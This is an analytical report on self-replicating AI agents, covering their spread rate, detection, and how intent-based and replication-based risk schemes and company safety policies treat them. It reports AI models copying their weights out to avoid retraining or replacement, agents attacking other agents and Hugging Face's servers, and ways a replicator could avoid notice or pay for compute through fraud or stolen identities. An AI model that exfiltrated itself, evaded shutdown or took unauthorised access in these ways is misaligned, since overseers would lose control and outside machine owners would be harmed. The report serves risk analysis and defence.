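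Martin's criticism applies mainly to what Anthropic demonstrated, while the warning is about what happens if small models keep improving. He is right that running a small model on cheap TV boxes isn't a crisis, and botnets of badly protected devices are an old problem. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more cautious in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). She thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

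### What could raise the ceiling

R depends on the success rate and the number of suitable targets. The success rate can't go above 100%, so a replicator that already succeeds a third of the time can at most triple its R by becoming more reliable. Any larger increase has to come from more targets, which the replicator could gain by attacking better-protected machines, running on weaker ones or paying for its own.

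Copies can become more reliable by learning from one another. In one of Anthropic's tests, each generation of Qwen3.5-9B left notes for the next about how to get a model running on a new machine. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Volný gives a final rate of 61% to 84%.

The difference could decide whether a population grows. If every other step always works and each copy has 1.5 suitable targets on average, R starts at 0.68. It rises to 1.26 if the success rate reaches 84%, but only to 0.92 if the rate reaches 61%. In the second case, the population would still die out unless the copies kept learning.

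This kind of learning would be faster than biological evolution, because a copy can pass on what it discovered while it was running. But notes can contain mistakes, and an agent that trusted them could spread a bad method to all its descendants. Defenders might also plant false notes.

A replicator with money could rent computers instead of breaking into them. The two smaller Qwen models that completed Palisade's test can each run on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. A copy that earned $50 a day, legally or through fraud, could pay for its own computer, and one that earned twice that could also pay for another copy. Its R would depend on how much it earned rather than on how many machines were vulnerable.

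Money would also limit the number of copies. Renting a million A100s would cost between $9 billion and $18 billion a year, even if that many were available at the same price. The copies would compete for the same work or victims, so the average copy would probably earn less as the population grew. Cloud companies could also ask customers for identification and close suspicious accounts, although a replicator might get around this by using stolen identities or paying people to rent computers for it.

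The number of machines that can run a capable model is likely to grow for commercial reasons, because companies are installing more GPUs and developers are making smaller models more capable. This would raise the maximum number of copies a self-replicating model could run, even if nobody worked on self-replication.

Different kinds of replicator could also complement each other. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, Anthropic suggests that a worst case might involve a swarm of different models with different ways of spreading. For example, a fast conventional program could do the routine work and use an AI model only when it reached an unfamiliar machine. That would avoid most of the delay in Anthropic's TV-box estimates.

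### What could lower it

The shortage of suitable GPUs is the strongest limit on replicators that carry their own models. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of Internet-connected servers have them. Guan and colleagues' worm partly gets around this by sharing GPUs, but each GPU can process only a limited number of queries, so a worm with few GPUs and many weak machines would slow down.

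Large files also make a replicator easier to notice. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and according to Tom's Hardware, the traffic from a model divided between many household devices would be very easy to detect. But the same traffic might look normal at a company that trains AI models, and a household might have no one monitoring its network. So a replicator would be easiest to notice in places that monitor their networks and do little AI work, such as a hospital or an accounting firm.

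Some agents in Palisade's experiment downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine, though nobody had suggested this. It saved them a transfer, but a population that relied on these downloads would have another weak point, because Hugging Face could block them.

Patching and better default security reduce the number of suitable targets, and defenders could use AI to speed up both. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and fix weaknesses. Clark imagines defenders releasing AI agents onto the Internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. These defensive agents could reach machines that their owners never patch.

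But a defensive agent that entered other people's machines without permission would raise many of the same problems as the worm. An agent that makes its own decisions could also malfunction in more ways than the useful worms that researchers abandoned. It would be safer for owners to run defensive AI on their own networks, although this would not protect owners who do nothing.

Defenders may have to improve quickly just to keep R from rising. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, released nine months apart, the success rate in Palisade's test rose more than fourteenfold, to 81%. To offset an increase that large, defenders would have to remove about 93% of the suitable targets. The rate can't rise that much again on this test, but the success rate on a harder test might jump similarly once models start to succeed against well-protected machines.

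### Would an AI system try?

People set the agent's goal in Palisade's tests and in Guan and colleagues' experiment, so those results are weak evidence about rogue replication. AISI observed no spontaneous attempts at replication, which is better evidence, but only for the models and situations it tested.

Models have tried to copy themselves when other researchers put them in different situations. Air and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who gave models access to a system for managing programs on many computers and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that some models tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that the developer would replace them.

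The largest effect came from an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity to copy its weights out, the model did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This shows that training can make a model much more likely to copy its weights out, even when no one instructs it to. Because the researchers created both the motive and the opportunity, the rates don't estimate how often the model would try this in ordinary use.

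Three Claude agents in Anthropic's August test, described earlier, used self-replicating malware against each other during an ordinary coding job. Nobody had asked for malware, so this is closer to unprompted replication. However, the agents seem to have used it to attack each other in a dispute over shared files, not to get copies of Claude onto new machines. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* recommended isolating agents from important systems and giving them only the access they need, which would make both kinds of copying harder.

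Even a very low tendency to self-replicate could matter if people run enough agents. Suppose an agent tries to copy itself without permission once in every million jobs. At 100 million jobs a day, that would be 100 attempts daily. Almost all of them might fail because the agent had no access to its weights or to a suitable machine, but developers couldn't dismiss the tendency just because it was too rare to notice in tests.

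Developers are also training models to work on longer tasks with less supervision. Air and colleagues expect this to encourage the kind of self-preservation that Omohundro predicted. The evidence so far suggests only that models sometimes try to copy themselves when their instructions, training or circumstances make copying useful. Nobody has shown that current models have a goal of replicating that persists from one task to the next.

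If copies began to spread, selection could favour those that made more copies. This could happen even if the model itself stayed the same, provided the copies inherited different notes and instructions.

### What a surviving population would still lack

If a population of AI replicators got R above 1 and survived every removal attempt, it could do a lot of damage, but people already live with botnets. Anthropic advises making systems harder to infect but also preparing for replicators that are "here to stay", a phrase quoted by Tom's Guide.

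The population would need much more ability than cheap devices can give it to become an existential threat. The equivalent of 40 H100s could run many simple agents slowly, but it is tiny compared with what large AI companies use. Breaking into data centres could let the population grow faster and run better models, and The Korea Times reports that Anthropic thinks future systems might target the processors there. But these processors are expensive and their owners usually want to use them, so a large theft of computing power would probably attract attention.

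Copies might also improve by installing newer models as developers publish them. An old replicator could then become more dangerous without discovering anything itself. But the new model might refuse the instructions it inherited or interpret them differently, so the more often a population changed models, the harder it would be to keep the same aim.

Even copies of the same model don't automatically cooperate. The three Claude agents fought over a shared program, whereas hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face. Their behavior depended on their instructions and circumstances as well as their weights. A million copies that all tried to get the same GPU might spend most of their effort competing with each other, which would make them less of a threat to people.

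The population would then need power over something people can't do without, such as electricity, weapons or the government. The methods that help copies survive would be a disadvantage here. A small model on a neglected TV box lasts because nobody notices it or cares enough to unplug it. If it tried to give orders to a government, many people would have a reason to search for it, and they would readily unplug millions of household devices to stop it.

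This protection would be much weaker if the copies ran on machines that people couldn't safely switch off, such as those in hospitals and power stations. None of the 2026 experiments tested whether AI replicators could get onto such machines.

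## What this means for dividing AI risk into misuse and misalignment

If a company finds that an AI agent on its server is installing itself on other machines, the cause could be misuse by a criminal or misalignment of the agent. The files on the server and the damage could be the same in both cases.

### Where the division comes from

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described an earlier version of this division, between misuse and accidents, as the field's prevailing approach. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, especially maliciously, for example to make fake videos or automate phishing. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misunderstanding its surroundings and crashing. Misalignment belongs with accidents in this scheme, although "accident" is an odd word for a system that persistently and competently pursues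 the wrong aim.

The division helped people decide whom to consult and what to do. Those who worried about misuse looked for lessons in biotechnology and other fields whose discoveries can help or harm. They discussed reviewing research before publication and keeping powerful tools away from anyone likely to abuse them. Those who worried about accidents turned to machine-learning engineers and tried to make systems easier to understand and less likely to fail in new circumstances.

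Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both groups were looking only at the last step in a chain of causes. Their example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better vision software would not have removed that pressure.

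Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore proposed adding a structural perspective, which means asking how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect their use of it. This perspective is most useful when changing one person's behavior would leave the risk about the same. They suggest that asking why a slope was so steep may help more than asking what set off the avalanche.

The reproduction number (R) of a worm or an AI replicator is structural in this sense because it depends on how many machines share a weakness, how quickly their owners fix it and, for an AI replicator, how many of those machines can run the model. Arresting one criminal or retraining one careless engineer doesn't change any of these factors.

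Later schemes kept misuse and rearranged the rest. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists several other schemes. One has misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and another has malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Chin calls the choice of categories "fairly subjective", but most of these schemes include malicious use under one name or another, and none has a category for things that copy themselves.

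### Sorting the cases

This table sorts the cases from earlier sections by what the people who started each event intended (rows) and whether copies spread to new hosts (columns).

| | Copies spread to new hosts | No copies spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm intended** | NotPetya (about $10 billion in damage), WannaCry (about $1 billion), Stuxnet (perhaps 1,000 centrifuges) | Tokyo sarin attack (14 deaths), the anthrax letters of 2001 (5 deaths), the AI agent's intrusion at a European telecom company (14 organisations attacked) |
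| **Harm not intended** | Morris worm (at least 1 in 20 computers on the Internet), the 1977 influenza (worldwide but fairly mild), the parasite that may have wiped out Christmas Island's native rats | CrowdStrike outage (millions of computers), the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (dozens of servers) |

Some of these placements are debatable. OpenAI's agents meant to break into Hugging Face, but OpenAI didn't intend this. Much of the damage NotPetya did outside Ukraine was unintended, because its makers wanted to hurt Ukraine. Morris's intentions are still unclear.

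In the left-hand column, the harm spread far beyond where it started, whether or not anyone intended harm. In the top right, the harm was roughly proportional to the attackers' effort. This supports the modest claim that copying weakens the link between a person's effort and how far the harm reaches. The CrowdStrike outage is an exception, since it involved no copying but disabled more machines than WannaCry or Stuxnet infected.

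The table gives much less support to the claim that copying makes harm severe. The cases in the left column range from a mild pandemic to the loss of two species, and the most damaging worms were written by people who wanted to do damage. Reach seems to vary by column, but severity depends on what the replicator does to each host.

Ten or so cases can't establish a pattern, especially when each was chosen to illustrate a point. The sample omits thousands of worms that soon died out and millions of ordinary crimes. Adding the Black Death, which nobody is known to have engineered, would make unintended replication look by far the deadliest category. Adding the Second World War, which killed tens of millions of people without anything copying itself, would make intended harm without replication look almost as deadly.

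No case in the table came close to being an existential catastrophe for humanity. The only extinctions were of two rat species on Christmas Island, and losses on one small island are weak evidence about 8 billion people. The table also has no category that fits the most worrying AI scenario well, in which the people who started the process meant no harm but the replicator itself deliberately pursues people.

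### One replicator under two names

The best argument against the division is that it separates events that call for the same response. If an AI replicator is spreading, defenders need to remove its copies, fix the weaknesses it exploits and cut off the machines that run its model, whoever launched it.

Defenders may not know who launched an attack. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might have attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. A response team that had to classify the attack as misuse or misalignment before acting would have lost that week.

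Some preventive measures also apply to both misuse and misalignment. Chin lists protective measures for each kind of intent, and those for intentional harm include checking who customers are, disrupting malicious users, and strengthening cybersecurity and the security of the model itself. The last two would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out of its developer's network, since the barriers that keep a thief from reaching the weights can also stop a model from sending them out.

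Developers have been building barriers of this kind. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that late in 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, with the stated purpose of making theft harder. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, while the company's strongest models try to find a way out. It groups these protections by stage (research, use by employees and release to customers) instead of by intent. A network with no route to the Internet gives the same protection whatever a model's reason for trying to leave.

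An AI worm that escapes its author's control also changes from a misuse problem into a misalignment problem, and it would make little sense for one group of defenders to hand it to another at that point.

### What still depends on intent

The division between misuse and misalignment is more useful for dealing with the source of an outbreak than with its spread. For example, a state might deter a criminal by threatening prison. It can't threaten an AI model in the same way, but it can make the developer pay for carelessness, which gives the developer a reason to test and guard its models better. Courts also need to know who did what and why before they can decide on punishment or compensation. Open-weight models complicate this, because the person who launches a worm and the company that published the model may both have contributed.

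Intent also affects how often outbreaks start. The number of malicious releases depends on how many people want to release a self-replicating agent and are able to, while the number of unprompted outbreaks depends on how many agents are running and how often each tries to copy itself. A developer might sharply reduce unprompted outbreaks by retraining one model, but there is no similar fix for malicious releases. Still, if enough agents are running, even a very rare tendency to self-copy could lead to more attempts than criminals make.

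Cases also differ in whether people keep improving the replicator, as they did with Mirai and Shai-Hulud. Arresting those people can stop the improvements, even though the old copies keep running. If the replicator is an AI agent that adapts on its own, the copies improve themselves, and there may be nobody to arrest.

The cause also matters for the copies that haven't escaped. If a criminal launched a replicator based on a widely used model, other users could probably keep using that model. If the model escaped on its own, every other copy might have the same tendency, including those its developer uses for research. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down a family of research models, which would have made little sense if one customer had committed the crime. So the claim that the response would be the same in both cases is true only of copies on strangers' machines, not of copies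 the developer still controls.

Sorting risks by intent helps people decide how to prevent the next release and what to do about its source. Sorting them by replication helps people decide how urgently to act and whether stopping the source will end the harm. Someone who considers only intent might arrest a worm's author and assume the danger has passed, even though copies may still be spreading. Considering only replication could lead to cleaning up repeated outbreaks without asking why they keep happening.

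### Where a shared defence saves more

A calculation with invented numbers shows when it is better to work on the spread of a catastrophe than on its source. The chance that a catastrophe starts, becomes global and ends in extinction is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that it starts, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

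Suppose the same replicator could get out in two ways. A malicious release has *c* = 0.10 and an accidental one has *c* = 0.05. Once it is out, it behaves identically, so *g* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.01 in both cases. This gives

malicious: 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0002

accidental: 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The total is 0.0003, or three in 10,000, if we ignore the tiny chance that both happen. Policymakers can afford one measure that halves one of the factors.

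| Measure | Malicious risk | Accidental risk | Total | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | |
| Halve *g* for both | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Halve the malicious *c* | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Halve the accidental *c* | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.00025 | 0.00005 |

Halving *g*, perhaps through faster patching, removes one and a half times as much risk as halving the chance of a malicious release. It removes as much risk as halving both values of *c* through two separate programmes. An organisation with separate budgets for misuse and misalignment could miss this, because each department would count only its own share of the benefit. The misalignment department would count a risk reduction of 0.00005 from faster patching, which is a third of the total.

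The advantage depends on the defence working equally well against malicious and accidental releases. It may not, because an attacker can study a new defence before choosing a method. Suppose this lets the attacker avoid half of the defence's effect, so that *g* falls from 0.2 to 0.15 for a malicious release but to 0.1 for an accidental one. The defence then removes 0.00005 from each risk, or 0.0001 in total, the same as halving the malicious *c*. If attackers can avoid more than half of the effect, preventing malicious releases is the better choice.

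Cost matters as well. Halving *g* might mean repairing millions of machines with different owners, whereas halving the malicious *c* might mean better screening at a few companies. If halving *g* costs more than 1.5 times as much as halving the malicious *c*, then halving the malicious *c* removes more risk for the same money.

A shared defence also doesn't reduce risks that lack the shared factor. Suppose there is a third risk of 0.0003, from a central AI system that people can't remove from power. Patching household devices wouldn't reduce it, so a policy aimed only at replication would leave at least half of the total risk in place. The example therefore supports looking for factors that several risks have in common. Replication is one such factor, and a model's access to important systems may be another.

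### Classifications that cut across the division

Some researchers have started from the outcome instead of the cause. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classify loss of control by how many people an event affects and how badly (its severity), and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm (its persistence). They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on these two scales, using economic impact as a proxy, and identified three degrees:

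- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It falls below the level of economic damage that the US government uses to identify national-level events.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction.

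The cause of a loss of control doesn't determine how severe it is. Stix and colleagues expect loss of control to come either from misalignment or from what they call pure malfunctions, which might happen even if researchers completely solved the alignment problem. In both cases, they advise developers and users to consider where they deploy a system, what resources it can access and what it is permitted to do, and to grant no more than its task needs.

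In this scheme, self-replication most directly affects persistence, because a replicator is hard to interrupt if R stays above 1 somewhere defenders can't reach. But persistence and severity don't always rise together. Anthropic's "digital slime mold", a population of slow copies on neglected household devices, could be almost impossible to eradicate and still do little damage. It would be too persistent to count as a deviation but too mild to count as bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues say their boundaries aren't exact, and cases like this are a reason to keep persistence and severity as separate scales instead of reducing them to three degrees.

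The scheme also leaves out the gradual loss of human power, which Stix and colleagues consider too uncertain to classify. That loss could be existential if permanent, and it may be one of the outcomes that depend least on copying.

Even experts who agree that loss of control is dangerous define it differently. Stix and colleagues point out that the International AI Safety Report describes situations with no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't require the loss to be irreversible. A rogue replicator that engineers took three months to remove could count as loss of control under the European definition but perhaps not under the report's.

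Chin goes further and treats intent as one of seven dimensions. The others are competency (whether the AI system causes harm by succeeding or by failing), entity (whether people or AI systems act), polarity (whether there is one agent or several), linearity (whether causes lead to effects directly or through feedback and cascades), reach (whether the harm extends to outsiders) and order (whether the harm is a direct or indirect effect).

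Chin then rates six risks on these dimensions. Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons count as intentional, while gradual loss of control counts as unintentional. Chin rates intent as "variable" for sudden loss of control, because the AI system needs only to be competent enough to carry out a catastrophic plan. This is an advantage over a strict division into misuse and misalignment, which would force a choice between the two.

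Replication isn't one of Chin's seven dimensions. Linearity comes closest, since Chin associates non-linear risks with feedback loops, cascading effects and rare but enormous harms. Yet the scheme rates both weapons and cyberattacks as linear. That rating seems right for a nerve agent but wrong for a contagious virus, and Chin's worked example for weapons is a biological release that could lead to a pandemic. Chin's historical examples are also mixed, since the anthrax letters, used for weapons, didn't cause spread between people, while Stuxnet, used for cyberattacks, was a worm that copied itself.

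Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that others may be useful. Adding replication as a dimension would separate anthrax from smallpox, and a break-in at one company from a worm, even though all four attacks could be intentional. It would also group smallpox with a rogue AI replicator, though the two would still differ on intent and entity.

### Replication thresholds in company policies

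AI developers have had to decide whether the ability to replicate should by itself trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic at first decided that it should. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, took effect in September 2023 and listed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability" in a model as one condition for moving to stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3 (quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*).

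In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would get further tests, and Anthropic would speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but the stricter rules would no longer apply automatically. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the new test measured whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, abilities that could be precursors to either full replication or automated AI research.

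According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company made the change because it came to believe that these abilities, at the levels it first had in mind, didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards. It had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. The change fits the evidence on computer worms, which suggests that the ability to spread is a poor predictor of harm.

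Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, has no replication threshold. Its table of thresholds covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic's general reasons for the rewrite were that fixed capability levels had turned out to be more ambiguous than expected and that one company couldn't meet the most demanding requirements alone. Neither the announcement nor the changelog gives a specific reason for dropping replication.

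The sabotage threshold is the closest replacement. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. The main example is a system inside an AI company that could interfere with the training of its successors. Its trusted position would make it dangerous even if it never spread to another machine. Anthropic's policy therefore moved from a concern close to the replication view towards one that combines purpose with central control.

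By version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic had renamed this threshold "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". Although the new name mentions only misalignment, the definition still covers systems that somebody directs towards sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, likewise puts the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment in its section on misalignment. If an employee secretly trained a model to sabotage its successors, that would be misuse by the employee and, from the company's point of view, misalignment. The two categories can therefore overlap even when nothing replicates.

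OpenAI made a similar move in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on "Tracked Categories" of dangerous capability, which The Decoder reported were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put autonomous replication and adaptation in a second group, "Research Categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests. To be tracked, a capability had to create a risk that was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, and OpenAI said the research categories didn't yet meet these criteria.

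Fortune (2025) reported that several people welcomed a stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disliked the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he rejected the argument that these risks were "insufficiently mature", pointing out that RepliBench results published that week showed models getting close to autonomous replication.

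Mowshowitz's objection has become stronger since then. Several groups have now measured parts of self-replication, so it would be hard to argue that the capability isn't measurable. It is less clear whether it is severe enough. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's position was that replication mattered when it came with some other particular risk. That explains severity reasonably well but irreversibility less well, because replication can make a stoppable harm impossible to stop.

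OpenAI's cybersecurity category may also catch much of what a replication threshold would. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in that category. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model that can do this has overcome one of the main obstacles to spreading by itself. But an AI replicator that ran on poorly protected devices wouldn't need such skill, so it could stay below the cybersecurity threshold and still get R above 1.

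Both companies' policies were still changing in late 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way, though OpenAI still used the existing framework to assess Astra two weeks later. In October, Anthropic removed a completed goal from its list of safety plans, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal, a defence against misuse, was to get better at finding ways around its own filters for chemical and biological weapons. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written item in Swedish, cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. According to Mathur, Amodei proposed laws around the end of that month to limit recursive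 self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

Both companies thus kept thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research after downgrading replication. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, they prioritized leverage over cascades. One reason to do so is that faster research could bring every other danger sooner, including replication. Another is that a developer can closely watch its own research but not millions of household devices.

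Both companies also group chemical with biological weapons, although only some biological weapons can spread by themselves. Grouping them makes sense for preventing misuse, since the same filters and customer checks can work against both, but it makes less sense for setting the level of protection. A mistake that helps someone make a nerve agent could kill many people, while one that helps someone make a contagious virus could start a pandemic.

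Restoring a replication threshold would not deal with the danger that Anthropic described in October 2026. Anthropic warned about small models that could run on household devices, and its experiments used models that anyone can download. Its policy applies to its own models, so even a strict threshold wouldn't stop a criminal from launching somebody else's. A limit on open-weight models would have to bind whoever publishes them and apply before publication, because a developer can't recall weights that other people have copied.
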